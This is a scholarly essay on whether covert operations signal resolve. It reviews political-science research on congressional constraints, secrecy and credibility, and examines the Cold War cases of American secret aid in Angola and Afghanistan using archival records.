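Gregory Smith tested this assumption in *Secret but Constrained* (*International Organization*, 2019). Smith compared how divided government, when the president's opponents control Congress, affected covert operations initiated by the CIA and American uses of military force during the Cold War. If secrecy let presidents avoid congressional constraints, divided government should not have reduced covert operations, and might have increased them.

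Smith found that presidents were significantly less likely to initiate covert operations under divided government. Smith also found no distinguishable trade-off between covert operations and open military force, so presidents do not seem to have routinely substituted one for the other. Smith concludes that democratic leaders often face political penalties even when they act in secret, and that covert operations should therefore let them convey resolve credibly.

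The pattern changed after Congress reformed its oversight of intelligence in 1975. Before then, the majority party knew much more about covert operations than the minority did, so a president had more to fear when the opposition held the majority. The reforms narrowed this gap. Smith's results suggest that the constraint on presidents then became more uniform, since they faced informed opponents even when their own party controlled Congress.

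Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, dispute the role of divided government. They studied American attempts at covert regime change from 1947 to 1989 and measured how much attention legislators paid to intelligence oversight each year from the text of congressional floor speeches. In their main model, a new operation was less than a third as likely in a year of high attention as in a year of low attention. Divided government had no statistically significant effect.

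They also point to cases that don't fit Smith's account well. Eisenhower ordered many covert operations while Democrats controlled both houses, and Congress barely protested. The number of covert interventions began to fall in the late 1960s, before the oversight reforms, and rose again in the 1980s, when many of those reforms were still in force.

Smith looks at CIA operations more broadly than Nedal and Schramm, who look at attempts to change governments. Statistics may not be able to settle the matter anyway, because the second study covers only 43 years, and congressional interest in the CIA rose and fell in a few large waves that coincided with other changes, such as the aftermath of Vietnam. But both studies find that domestic politics restrained presidents who acted in secret.

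White House records show officials worrying about this. In 1975 the Ford administration was considering secret aid to two groups fighting a Soviet-backed movement for control of Angola. By then it had to brief six congressional committees on covert operations. Nedal and Schramm quote William Colby, the head of the CIA, who wanted to start by sending money so the recipients could buy their own weapons. "I'm scared of the Congress on this," Colby said. Later that year Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, remarked that in 1960 the United States would have won. Colby agreed, and blamed the need to "tip-toe through the tulips with Congress".

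Kissinger's comparison with 1960 suggests how much the domestic risk could vary. In the mid-1950s the Senate voted 59 to 27 against a proposal by Senator Mike Mansfield for a joint committee to oversee the CIA. When Mansfield raised the idea again at a White House meeting in May 1960, Eisenhower rejected it, and every other member of Congress in the room sided with the president. A president who ordered a covert operation in those years took a much smaller political risk than Ford did in 1975. In terms of domestic risk, the same operation would therefore have been weaker evidence of resolve.

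Opposition at home makes an operation a stronger signal only if it deters unresolved leaders proportionally more than resolved ones. In the earlier example, 80 percent of resolved leaders and 60 percent of unresolved ones would launch the useful operation, so a rival who sees it should be 36 percent confident that the leader is resolved. If a hostile Congress cuts those figures to 70 and 20 percent, the rival's confidence should rise to 60 percent. If Congress instead halves both figures, to 40 and 30 percent, the rival's confidence should stay at 36 percent. There are far fewer operations in both cases, so Smith's finding is compatible with either one and does not prove that the remaining operations are better signals.

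Evidence that presidents faced political risks also doesn't show that foreign leaders noticed them. A Soviet official could read the speeches in Congress, but Colby made his remarks in closed meetings. The official would have had to connect an operation that few Americans knew about with a political risk that the president discussed only in private. Outsiders would find the domestic risk even harder to judge in a dictatorship, where there may be no open opposition to watch.

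Visible opposition can also make a threat less believable, because it puts further funding in doubt. By January 1976 Kissinger was complaining to a French official that Cuba could send 10,000 men to Angola while the United States was "unable to even send money". Anyone following the administration's fight with Congress from abroad could have concluded that the administration cared a great deal about Angola, but that Congress was about to stop it from doing more.

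## Does choosing secrecy show weakness instead of resolve?

An unresolved leader might avoid a covert operation because it costs more than doing nothing. But it usually costs less than open war, so a rival may wonder why a government that cared so much did not send its army. O'Rourke raises this problem for all three of the costs that Carson and Yarhi-Milo rely on.

Leaders also don't have to account in public for what a secret war costs. A leader who feared that heavy spending would lock them into a commitment would therefore prefer to act covertly. Secrecy would also appeal to a leader who feared retaliation, since governments often use it to reduce that risk. And a leader who hides an operation from voters may expect them to dislike it, so the rival could expect the leader to drop it once it came out. O'Rourke quotes Richard Helms, a former CIA director, who said the agency designed covert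 actions "so that these things did not explode in the President's face".

O'Rourke accepts that the costs of covert action are real, but points out that they are smaller than the costs of acting openly. A rival who finds foreign rifles in rebel hands can infer that the government that supplied them was willing to bear some costs, but may have been unwilling to bear greater ones.

### How often the United States chose secrecy

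In the 2017 review, O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts to change a foreign government during the Cold War and only 6 overt ones. O'Rourke's 2018 book, *Covert Regime Change*, gives 64 covert attempts, which is the better number because it comes from the finished dataset. By either count, the United States attempted regime change covertly at least ten times as often as overtly.

*Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) discusses the book's finding that 25 of the 64 covert attempts, or 39 percent, brought an American-backed government to power. About two thirds of the overt attempts succeeded, or four of six, but six attempts are too few for a firm comparison.

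According to O'Rourke, American officials also expected open force to work better than covert action in Guatemala, where the CIA helped overthrow President Jacobo Árbenz in 1954, and in Chile, where the United States worked against Salvador Allende and his allies between 1964 and 1973. They acted covertly anyway because they did not think either country was worth an invasion.

The United States kept trying to overthrow governments aligned with the Soviet Union even though its first eighteen attempts all failed. Ryan Grauer, one of the roundtable's reviewers, finds this persistence hard to reconcile with careful calculation. O'Rourke's explanation is that secrecy lowers the chance of success moderately but lowers the cost dramatically, so leaders conclude that they might as well try. A government that makes many low-cost attempts that are unlikely to succeed need not care very much about any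 one of them.

Jon Lindsay, another reviewer, argues that a covert plot to overthrow a government signals that the plotters are not willing to risk everything. A government that discovers such a plot is fighting for survival, so it can resist hard and expose the plot, confident that it cares more than the plotters do. Lindsay thinks the discovery should even be some comfort, because "it could be worse".

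The numbers measure what American leaders preferred, but not what anyone concluded from it. They also concern attempts to overthrow governments, which are closer to brute force than to coercion because a government can't meet a demand that it cease to exist. Soviet leaders watching events in Guatemala, unlike Árbenz, would have wanted to know how far the United States would go against Soviet interests elsewhere. Still, if covert action was the ordinary, inexpensive choice for Washington, a rival had good reason not to take it automatically as a sign of resolve.

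### What else could the government have done?

Carson and Yarhi-Milo anticipate the objection that secrecy shows weakness. In a passage that O'Rourke quotes, they argue that when leaders can't realistically use open force, because of domestic opposition or for some other reason, observers will "compare observed covert action to the more plausible alternatives of inaction or diplomacy". A secret arms shipment, for example, looks bold compared with a diplomatic protest.

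A covert operation can signal weakness instead of resolve. Suppose a rival thinks that, out of 100 leaders it might be facing, 50 care too little to act at all, 30 care enough for a covert operation but not for open war, and 20 care enough for open war. If nothing prevents open intervention, those 20 send the army. A rival that sees only a covert operation therefore lowers its estimate of the chance that it faces a leader willing to fight openly from 20 percent to zero.

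Now suppose that something rules out open intervention, so the 20 highly resolved leaders act covertly along with the other 30. Because 20 of the 50 who act are highly resolved, a rival who sees the same operation as before now raises its estimate of the chance that the leader is highly resolved from 20 to 40 percent.

Whether secrecy shows weakness therefore depends largely on whether something really ruled out open intervention, and O'Rourke asks how severe the potential consequences must be to do so. In operations against the Soviet Union and its East European allies, Washington immediately rejected open intervention because it might start a third world war, and Moscow could infer that reason. In most other American interventions, O'Rourke argues, leaders held back from open force because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops, not because of the potential consequences.

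An obstacle should count as a constraint only if it would have stopped even a leader who cared a great deal. The danger of nuclear war meets this standard, but the drawbacks of invading Guatemala do not, because one would expect them to deter a leader who did not care very much. If they counted, so would any drawback that kept a leader from acting, and one could use the reply to explain away any sign of reluctance.

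Some obstacles are harder to classify. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes a book that gives international law a large role in the choice of secrecy. The United States intervened openly in the Dominican Republic and Grenada, where officials could cite the presence of American citizens and the backing of international organisations. They had no such justification in Cuba and Chile, so they acted covertly. On this account, legal constraints explain the secrecy in Chile, whereas O'Rourke attributes it to low stakes. A foreign leader at the time would have had to choose between these explanations with far less evidence than historians have.

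Law also deters open action mainly by making it more damaging to the government. A government that openly breaks its legal commitments loses credibility and looks hypocritical, but a determined one may accept that. A legislature that withholds funds comes closer to preventing action, although a president who cared enough might risk more political support to change its mind.

A leader may also keep an intervention secret because a small operation is enough. Dan Reiter, in the roundtable edited by Goddard, points out that an intervention has to be fairly limited to stay covert. The Soviet Union could limit its role in Vietnam because North Vietnam was holding its own. China had no such choice in Korea in October 1950, when United Nations forces had overrun the North and American troops were at the Chinese border. Driving them off the peninsula required an army too large to hide. If Reiter is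 right, the small Soviet presence in Vietnam was weak evidence that Moscow would never have sent more.

The purpose of an operation also matters. The Modern War Institute's *The Appeal of Covert Action* argues that leaders accept more risk to prevent a loss, such as the collapse of a friendly government, than to make a gain, such as the removal of a hostile one. If this is right, a rival would be unwise to judge from American caution in Chile what the United States would do if an ally were about to fall.

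Carson and Yarhi-Milo's reply therefore works best when both sides can see an obstacle that would stop even a determined leader. It does not work for Guatemala, and in many other cases the rival has to guess whether such an obstacle exists. The reply also implies that threats of open war are less credible. If fear of nuclear war kept a leader from sending the army this month, it will probably do so next month too. The rival may conclude that the leader is highly resolved and still not expect open war, but it should expect more covert action and more persistence with it.

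### Resolve with restraint

Perhaps a rival can see both strength and weakness in covert action. In *Secret Wars*, Carson argues that a covert intervention shows that a government takes its interests seriously enough to intervene but is cautious enough to avoid an open provocation. Winter-Levy quotes Carson calling this a "blend of moderate resolve and moderate restraint".

Covert intervention can help keep a war small by signaling both resolve and restraint. Each side in a limited war has to work out whether the other is preparing to widen it. If one side sends pilots in disguise, its rival can infer that it should not expect an easy victory and that the intervener is trying to avoid a general war. The rival therefore has less reason to strike first out of fear.

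Governments can combine open and secret action in the same war. Under President Lyndon Johnson, the United States fought openly in North and South Vietnam but kept its operations in Laos covert. Carson suggests that this let Johnson show Americans a firm response while limiting the danger of the riskier operations. Jessica Weeks, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, had noted that a leader who acts only in secret may look passive at home. Carson also cites confrontations between Iran and the United States in 2019 and 2020, and argues that observers could take a covert response as a wish to calm things down and an open one as an invitation to a wider conflict.

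John Schuessler reports in the same roundtable that Carson's theory accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions in the book's main case studies, which cover Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. This is good evidence that leaders chose secrecy to control escalation, but less direct evidence that their rivals recognised the restraint and were reassured by it.

Schuessler also suspects that major powers fought these wars in secret largely because the stakes were moderate and they "could afford to lose" them. Schuessler would not expect the same secrecy if the United States and China fought over Taiwan, where the stakes are high. This is a milder form of O'Rourke's objection, but it still fits Carson's account. If covert action shows moderate resolve, a rival is right to conclude that the sponsor cares, and may also be right to doubt that it would fight to the end.

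Secrecy can suggest that a government wants to avoid a wider war. That message is useful when the government is trying to limit a conflict, but less useful when it is making a threat. Suppose a government secretly blows up a neighbour's arms depot to back the warning "stop arming the rebels or we will invade". Its effort to hide its role suggests that it is anxious to avoid a war, so the neighbour may reasonably doubt that it would invade. An openly acknowledged air strike would have been more dangerous, but would have left less room for that doubt.

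Secrecy hardly weakens a smaller threat, such as "stop arming the rebels or you will lose more depots", because the government making it has just shown that it can and will carry out such attacks. The neighbour must then decide whether the arms shipments are worth more to it than the depots it expects to lose. Covert action can therefore support a demand the target can meet without giving up much, but it is poorly suited to forcing a government to surrender something it would fight a war to keep.

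Restraint can also be a pretence, since a hostile government may behave well in public while working against its rival in secret. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, use a formal model to argue that friendly behaviour can still be evidence of a government's intentions. In their account, keeping up a cooperative front while secretly pursuing a hostile policy is a burden, which a government with friendly intentions avoids because it has nothing to hide.

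For example, suppose a state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its neighbour is hostile. If every hostile government could act friendly for free, friendly behaviour would leave the estimate at 50 percent. But if the cost of pretending is high enough that only 40 percent of hostile governments bother, while all the friendly ones behave well, the estimate falls to about 29 percent:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 29 percent

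This kind of reassurance depends on the state finding nothing hostile. If it finds the neighbour's agents secretly arming rebels, it learns that the neighbour was hostile enough to go to the trouble of pretending to be friendly. In Carson's account, by contrast, the rival finds the covert operation and is partly reassured by its secrecy.

The two accounts are compatible because they involve hiding an operation from different people. Hiding it from the rival's leaders suggests an intention to deceive them, while hiding it only from the public suggests an intention to avoid a wider war. But leaders who discover an operation can't always tell whether they were meant to, so they may see treachery in secrecy that was intended as restraint.

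### Giving the target a way out

Secrecy also affects the target, whose leaders may fear looking weak more than they fear the concession itself. In Kurizaki's model, both governments have a domestic audience, and the target's audience can punish its leader for giving in to a public threat. A private threat can therefore be as effective as a public one in compelling the target.

Secrecy can make up for a loss of credibility by letting the threatened leader back down unseen, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the neighbour's leader would lose 4 by no longer arming the rebels, and another 3 by being seen to back down. Ignoring the threat would mean losing 10 if the other government carried it out, and nothing if it was bluffing. The leader would lose 7 by giving in to a public threat, so would do so only if the chance of attack seemed higher than 70 percent. Making the threat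 private reduces that loss to 4, so any chance above 40 percent is enough.

In this case, a threat that the leader half believes would therefore succeed if made privately but fail if made publicly. The sender can also drop a private threat without embarrassment, which is partly why private threats are less credible.

Kurizaki's model is about threats made in words, but an unacknowledged attack may give the target a similar chance to back down quietly. If the neighbour's citizens think the depot exploded by accident, their leader can end the arms shipments and nobody will ask why. This works only if the leader can hide the concession as well as the reason for it. A leader can stop arms shipments without announcing it, but would find it hard to disguise a withdrawal from a disputed town.

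The target can also close off this way out by publicising the plot, which makes it harder for its leader to give in later. Lindsay expects a government that discovers a covert plot against it to do this. A target that cares more than its attacker, as Lindsay assumes, might welcome that constraint, but one considering giving in has reason to keep the attacker's secret.

When citizens do hear about an attack, a denial seems to calm them less if the evidence of guilt is strong. For *Denying the Obvious* (2024), Chase Bloch and Roseanne McManus asked Americans about a fictional attack that sank two American oil tankers. Everyone read that independent observers had identified the attacker, but some read that the attacker had admitted responsibility and others that it had denied responsibility. When the attacker was Iran, its denial reduced support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point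 scale. With much stronger evidence of Iran's guilt, the effect was less than a quarter as large and no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

Pischedda and Cheon's null result (2023) came from a different scenario, an explosion at a NATO base for which Russia either claimed or denied responsibility. In Bloch and McManus's first experiment, citizens' doubt about who was responsible explained more of the effect than concern for America's reputation or feeling insulted. Leaders with good intelligence would have less doubt, so a denial might calm them less than it calms citizens.

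### What moved the White House over Berlin

Katagiri and Min studied the Berlin Crisis, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. They ranked actions above private statements, and private statements above public ones, as signals of resolve. How far that ranking applies to covert action depends on what they counted and how large the effects were.

Katagiri and Min searched the New York Times for actions and found 91 hostile military events. In 81 of them, guards or soldiers detained or delayed military convoys and transports. The rest included seven nuclear or missile tests and the building of the Berlin Wall. They took private statements from 3,977 State Department documents, mostly telegrams from American diplomats, and public ones from the American monitoring service's translations of broadcasts and press statements. Another 3,726 documents recorded White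 House thinking.

They divided the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified about 1,900 of these by hand, marking whether each one showed a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They then trained a statistical model on these examples and used it to classify the rest. From the results, they counted the threats the Soviets made each week and the White House documents that expressed concern about Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5 a week.

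In the models that counted only statements by high-ranking officials, one more hostile act eventually added 0.29 to 0.37 White House documents, or 12 to 15 percent of the weekly average. One more private threat added 0.13 to 0.21 documents, or 5 to 8 percent. One more public threat added 0.04 to 0.07, or 2 to 3 percent, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

Actions clearly mattered most in these results. The gap between private and public statements is less certain, because the estimate for public statements by senior officials is so imprecise that their true effect could be as large as that of private ones. Katagiri and Min also rely on timing, assuming that a private threat helped to cause any rise in White House concern in the same week. Their count of documents expressing concern partly measures how much attention the White House was paying, not only how resolved it thought the Soviets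 were.

Most of the hostile acts were inexpensive. Stopping an American convoy took little more than a few soldiers at a checkpoint, but it could have led to a clash between nuclear powers. The result fits the idea that leaders respond to risk more than to expense, although Katagiri and Min did not compare convoy stoppages with more expensive acts such as missile tests.

They explain the ranking by how easily each kind of signal stands out. Hostile acts are rare and hard to miss. Public statements are very numerous and must serve several audiences at once, so they often conflict. Min describes private statements as infrequent, precise and directed at one audience. In October 1961 President Kennedy made much the same point to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whose private letter had opened a secret correspondence. Kennedy wrote that they could exchange messages "directed only to each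 other" while the public argument continued.

The study contains no covert operations as such, so it doesn't show that covert action is a strong signal because it is both private and an action. All 91 acts came from a newspaper, so they were public, and the private signals were all words.

The advantages may not carry over to covert operations either. A stopped convoy got the White House's attention because it was conspicuous, but a covert operation is usually less conspicuous and so could be harder to notice. It could also be harder to understand than a private letter, because a wrecked arms depot has no addressee or text. Sending a private message with the operation would solve that second problem, but Katagiri and Min did not test whether an action and a message together influenced the White House more than either did alone.

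## What did rivals infer from secret aid in Angola and Afghanistan?

Carson and Yarhi-Milo cite Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an attempt to convey intentions covertly, but they test their theory on Angola and Afghanistan, where the superpowers backed opposite sides. They use process tracing, which means following a decision step by step through records made at the time to check whether people reasoned as the theory predicts.

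The theory predicts that officials who approve secret aid will discuss what the rival will conclude from it. It also predicts that the rival's officials will notice the aid and infer how far the sender would go, as well as how well armed the rebels now are. A lack of such evidence in the records is hard to interpret, because officials don't write down every motive and archives release only part of what they hold.

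Carson and Yarhi-Milo report that both rivals and local partners observed the aid and drew inferences about resolve. They call secret arms programmes a credible "indicator" of resolve, a term that fits Jervis's idea of an index better than his idea of a deliberate signal.

### How the aid to Angola grew

Portugal's dictatorship fell in April 1974, and its colony Angola was to become independent on 11 November 1975. Three movements competed to rule Angola: the MPLA under Agostinho Neto, the FNLA under Holden Roberto and UNITA under Jonas Savimbi. In January 1975 they agreed to share power until independence, but sporadic fighting continued.

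Odd Arne Westad's *Moscow and the Angolan Crisis* (Cold War International History Project, *CWIHP Bulletin No. 8/9*, 1996) reconstructs Moscow's role from Soviet Communist Party archives. In early December 1974, when China was already arming the FNLA, Moscow planned to send the MPLA heavy weapons through neighbouring Congo. The CIA increased its support for the FNLA in late January 1975, after the Soviets had made this plan. Westad's dates therefore count against a House committee's later suggestion, quoted by William Blum, that this early American aid may have panicked the Soviets into arming the MPLA.

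Kissinger's notes for a June meeting, the Ford Presidential Library's *Talking Points for Secretary Kissinger* (1975), describe American interests in Angola as "important but by no means vital". Within three weeks, however, the MPLA controlled the capital, Luanda, and President Ford approved a covert programme to arm both its opponents. Westad puts the allocation at almost $50 million over three months. Kissinger later told senators that the United States had secretly sent $32 million in 1975, according to a New York Times item summarised in Ultimate70s' *Thursday January 29, 1976* (1976).

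By mid-August the MPLA was retreating. Fidel Castro asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to help transport Cuban troops to Angola. Brezhnev refused, partly because Soviet leaders feared that Washington would see the Cubans as Soviet proxies. Castro sent troops anyway, and the first combat units arrived in late September and early October. South Africa, which was helping UNITA, invaded in mid-October. Moscow decided to support the Cuban operation as soon as Angola became independent. According to Westad, the operation moved more than 12,000 Cuban soldiers by mid-January, along with tanks and fighter aircraft.

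Gleijeses, who drew on closed Cuban archives for *Havana's Policy in Africa, 1959-76*, told Westad that he had found no trace of Soviet support for the airlift before January 1976. American intelligence evidence supports Westad on this point. A CIA officer told a White House meeting in December 1975 that about 2,000 Cubans had flown the last leg in Soviet aircraft.

### Did Washington mean to send a message?

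In August 1975, Kissinger told the 40 Committee, the group of officials who approved American covert operations, "Our purpose is not to spend dollars, but to prevail," according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *123. Memorandum for the Record* (1975). When Colby, the head of the CIA, warned that the MPLA might win even so, Kissinger told him to stop saying that.

Twelve days later, according to *125. Memorandum for the Record* (1975), from the same collection, Colby offered the committee three levels of spending: it could "piddle around", make a concerted effort or go all out to win. Kissinger rejected the first, and Colby said he was not seriously proposing the last. The published minutes of both meetings have many deletions, but nobody in them discusses what Moscow should conclude from the aid. The officials wanted to change who won, which is closer to brute force than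 to coercion.

By December Washington and Moscow were also bargaining. On the 9th, Ford told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that he knew "in general what you are doing" in Angola. Kissinger offered to stop American supplies if Moscow stopped its airlift. Otherwise, he said, Washington would have to "insulate it or match it". Dobrynin remarked that equipment could also reach Angola indirectly through Zaire, "not that we accuse you of that". In this exchange, recorded in *224. Memorandum of Conversation*, both governments hinted that they knew about each other's secret aid. The exchange also included a demand, a threat and a promise to stop if the other side complied, which an arms shipment alone does not convey. The next day, Kissinger suggested to Dobrynin that all outside countries promise to send no more arms, according to the National Security Archive's *Telecon* (1975).

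The 40 Committee met again on 11 December. Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that they had needed more money "to stay in the ball game". Another official asked whether anything under discussion would be militarily significant, and Colby answered, "Nothing." This exchange, in *147. Memorandum for the Record* (1975), is the best American evidence that the aid had a signalling purpose, because weapons that will not change a battle may still affect what others believe. But Colby may have meant only the items discussed at that meeting. Moscow was also not the only audience, since Colby expected news of continued American efforts to encourage South Africa to stay in the war.

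Local allies judged the United States by the aid it delivered. In August, American intelligence overheard Roberto talking happily about what he was getting. By December he was complaining that Washington split its aid evenly between him and Savimbi, who also had South African help.

### What Moscow and Washington concluded

Soviet officials noticed the American aid early. Their embassy in Brazzaville, the capital of Congo, learned of the January increase and concluded that Roberto would soon try to seize power. That autumn, KGB officers there reported a dramatic rise in American aid. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, concluded that Washington had a long-term plan to arm Angolan, Zairean and mercenary forces on a large scale.

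Andropov's conclusion is the clearest Soviet inference about American resolve in Westad's account, because it concerns what the Americans would keep doing. Westad finds that the CIA's growing role helped persuade Soviet leaders to intervene more deeply. The American aid therefore seems to have conveyed commitment but failed to coerce Moscow into caution.

The South African invasion makes even this conclusion less certain. Moscow regarded the invasion as a joint American and South African effort, so the effect of the secret arms is hard to isolate. The MPLA already controlled less than a quarter of Angola and faced defeat. The invasion also made African governments more willing to accept outside help for the MPLA, so Moscow had good reason to intervene whether or not it thought Washington was resolved.

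American officials could also have misread Soviet resolve. Georgi Kornienko, then a senior Soviet diplomat, recalled learning from a cable that Cuban troops were about to land in Guinea on their way to Angola. He asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who telephoned Andropov and the defence minister. None of them had known. They decided to stop Castro, but the planes had already taken off. The planes were Soviet, stationed in Cuba, and Soviet advisers there had helped because they assumed Moscow had approved. Anyone who saw those planes would have overestimated what Brezhnev had agreed to at that point.

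Cuba's record shows that a rival can observe covert action for years and learn little from it. Gleijeses found that 40 to 50 Cubans fought in Guinea-Bissau each year from 1966 to 1974, and that American officials knew they were there. A former American ambassador to neighbouring Guinea said the Cuban presence "was not a big worry for us". Officials assumed that a handful of Cubans could achieve little so far from home, and the 1975 intervention in Angola stunned them. Cuba had repeatedly accepted burdens and risks in secret without leading Washington to expect more. However, Cuba was not trying to impress Washington, so its actions failed as an index (unintended evidence of resolve) rather than as a deliberate message.

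The Angolan records only partly support sunk costs, one of the three sources of credibility. The KGB noticed that the aid was growing, but there is no sign it knew how hard the spending was for the CIA, whose reserve fund was running out for the first time. The evidence of counter-escalation risk is stronger on the Soviet side than on the American side. Brezhnev's refusal in August shows that Soviet leaders thought provoking Washington was dangerous, and in November they accepted much of that danger. The American minutes from August record far more worry about leaks and critics than about Soviet retaliation.

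The records also show that American officials were aware of the domestic risk. In December Colby told the 40 Committee that he had expected the House Appropriations Committee to have him "ridden out on a rail" and was surprised by its reaction, which was milder than the Senate's.

### What did the Senate's vote teach Moscow?

On 18 December Kissinger complained to Ford that Congress was about to intervene "at the very moment when the Soviets begin to blink", and said that nobody would believe the United States again if it could not do this (Ford Presidential Library, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1975). The next day the Senate voted 54 to 22 to limit American activities in Angola to intelligence gathering (Voteview, *Key Vote 94th Congress > Senate > Vote 611*, 1975). Time put the aid at stake at only $37 million. A second measure, sponsored by Senator Dick Clark, extended the ban that winter.

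Kissinger later told senators that the Soviet airlift had stopped after Ford's warning on 9 December and resumed on 24 December, after the vote. If so, the timing suggests that Moscow took the warning seriously until Congress undercut it. But Kissinger wanted to blame Congress for the defeat, and a pause could have had practical causes. Westad describes a continuing build-up and mentions no Soviet decision to suspend it.

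South Africa's reaction is easier to trace. It withdrew towards the border partly because it was losing and partly because the Senate vote left it without American backing. As Carson and Yarhi-Milo would expect, this local partner had watched for signs of American commitment, and it saw that commitment disappear.

After the vote, Soviet leaders still seem to have thought that the United States might act outside Angola. A Soviet message that reached Washington on 9 January (State Department Office of the Historian, *239. Note From the Soviet Leadership to President Ford*, 1976) conceded nothing on Angola but warned against "rash actions", including action against countries that were helping the Luanda government. The warning presumably referred mainly to Cuba.

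Kissinger had little left to bargain with when he raised Angola in Moscow on 21 January. Brezhnev told him, "We need nothing in Angola," and said anyone could read in the press about the arms and mercenaries the West was sending (*249. Memorandum of Conversation*). In another exchange during the talks, published in the Wilson Center's *Meeting Transcript, Kissinger and Brezhnev Discuss Angola in Moscow* (2013), Gromyko said Moscow had given equipment to a legitimate government and sent no troops. Kissinger ended by telling him the United States could never accept 8,000 Cuban troops in Angola. A week later, Kissinger told senators that the administration was considering open aid, which would have to be considerably larger than the secret aid.

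In the reports Westad read, the main Soviet lesson was that the United States could be defeated in a local conflict, provided that Soviet forces could move men and weapons quickly and Moscow could direct its local allies. That lesson is more about Soviet ability than American will. But Westad also finds that Soviet leaders knew how reluctant Americans were to intervene after Vietnam, and thinks the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, would probably have been more cautious if it had expected Washington to respond in force. The Senate vote probably did more to confirm this view of the United States than to create it.

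Angola made Soviet leaders more confident. Karen Brutents, a senior party official who helped manage Moscow's policy in Africa and Asia, later claimed that intervening in Angola had led the Soviets to intervene in Ethiopia and then in Afghanistan. But he meant that Moscow had come to overestimate its ability to control foreign left-wing movements, so even his remark is weak evidence that the Senate's actions led Moscow to dismiss American threats.

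### Afghanistan and the Stinger missile

Afghan rebels, known as the mujahideen, were already fighting a communist government when President Carter approved secret help for them in July 1979. The first programme cost about half a million dollars and included no weapons. The Soviet army invaded that December, and within weeks the CIA was sending arms. It mostly bought Soviet-designed weapons from countries such as Egypt and China, because the rebels could plausibly have captured them. Pakistan's military intelligence service distributed the weapons, and Saudi Arabia matched the American money. Annual American spending rose from tens of millions of dollars in the early 1980s to several hundred million by 1986.

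American aid to the Afghan rebels was hardly a secret. In 1981 Egyptian president Anwar Sadat told an American television network that Washington was buying Egyptian weapons for them, and members of Congress argued openly for more aid. Afghanistan is therefore a fair test of whether unacknowledged aid can show resolve, but because the public could follow much of what was happening, it is a poor test of whether a private signal can.

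Pakistan bore most of the danger of retaliation. Its ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, wanted the war to hurt the Soviets without provoking them into attacking his country, and told his intelligence chief that the water in Afghanistan "must boil at the right temperature". Aircraft from the Soviet side bombed Pakistani border areas, and the Afghan secret service set off bombs in Pakistani cities. The United States was risking an important ally, which shows some resolve, but less than if it had run the same risk itself.

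In March 1985 President Reagan signed a directive that made driving out the Soviet army the goal of the programme. The administration then debated whether to supply the Stinger, an American shoulder-fired, heat-seeking missile. CIA officials and military chiefs at first resisted. They worried that supplying an American-made missile would make denial much harder and might provoke an attack on Pakistan, and that the Soviets might capture one and copy it. Reagan approved the missiles in early 1986. That September the rebels used them to shoot down three helicopters near Jalalabad.

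The decision to give Stinger missiles to the Afghan rebels has many features of a costly signal. Washington gave up much of its deniability and accepted a greater risk of escalation, when a less determined government might have kept buying Soviet-designed guns for the rebels. But the Stinger's supporters also had a straightforward military argument, because Soviet helicopters were doing the rebels serious damage.

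Soviet leaders were looking for a way to leave Afghanistan before the rebels fired their first Stinger. In October 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev told the Afghan leader, Babrak Karmal, to prepare to defend his government without Soviet troops. On 13 November 1986, according to the Politburo's minutes, Gorbachev complained that the army had been fighting for six years and might fight for another 20 or 30 unless the approach changed. The chief of the general staff said that Soviet soldiers had occupied every part of the country at some time, yet the rebels still held most of it. The Politburo aimed to withdraw within two years.

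At the same meeting Gromyko, by then head of state, said that the Americans had no interest in a settlement and benefited from a long war. He was judging American persistence, much as Andropov had over Angola. Secret aid was probably part of his evidence, but he could have reached the same view from American diplomacy. Most of the discussion was about the war itself, which the Soviet army was failing to win.

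Afghanistan gives some support to two of Carson and Yarhi-Milo's three sources of credibility. Counter-escalation risk has the clearest support, because American and Pakistani officials kept expanding the aid even though they worried about retaliation. Sunk costs also grew, and Moscow could see the weapons on the battlefield. Domestic risk probably did little to make the aid credible. Congress sometimes wanted to spend more than the CIA had requested, so leaders took no great political risk by providing aid.

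### Does secret aid show more than a willingness to give it?

O'Rourke found the case studies persuasive overall but somewhat circular. She asked whether a covert intervention can show that a state is also ready to take overt steps.

Andropov's and Gromyko's remarks answer part of her criticism. A captured rifle shows that somebody has already sent it, but Andropov inferred a long-term strategy and Gromyko expected the Americans to prefer a long war. Both went beyond the evidence to judge what the United States would do next.

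But both expected more of the same kind of action. In the Soviet records described here, no leader concluded from secret aid that American troops would follow. In mid-1975 Soviet experts did not expect a massive American intervention in Angola, and Andropov's later forecast was about American-equipped proxies and mercenaries. The January 1976 warning about "rash actions" does concern something beyond secret aid, but it was a response to a conversation between Kissinger and Dobrynin, so it is poor evidence of what the weapons alone had conveyed.

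Andropov's forecast was also wrong, because Congress stopped the programme within a few months. He may have judged Ford and Kissinger correctly, since they did want to continue, but an observer who infers persistence from a leader's resolve also has to consider who controls the funding.

Leaders may also react to secret aid simply because it changes the war. In mid-December 1975 Kissinger told European ministers that, at the current rate of reinforcement, the MPLA could take over within two months. He could estimate this from the number of soldiers and weapons, without judging Brezhnev's resolve. Soviet leaders likewise had to respond to the South African advance or see their ally defeated, whatever they believed about American intentions.

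The way the Soviet Union left Afghanistan also suggests that it withdrew because of the battlefield. Under the 1988 Geneva agreements, Moscow promised to withdraw, but Washington reserved the right to keep arming the rebels for as long as Moscow armed the Afghan government. Coercion normally requires an assurance that the pressure will stop if the target complies. The Soviet army completed its withdrawal in February 1989 without that assurance, which an army has reason to do when it cannot win.

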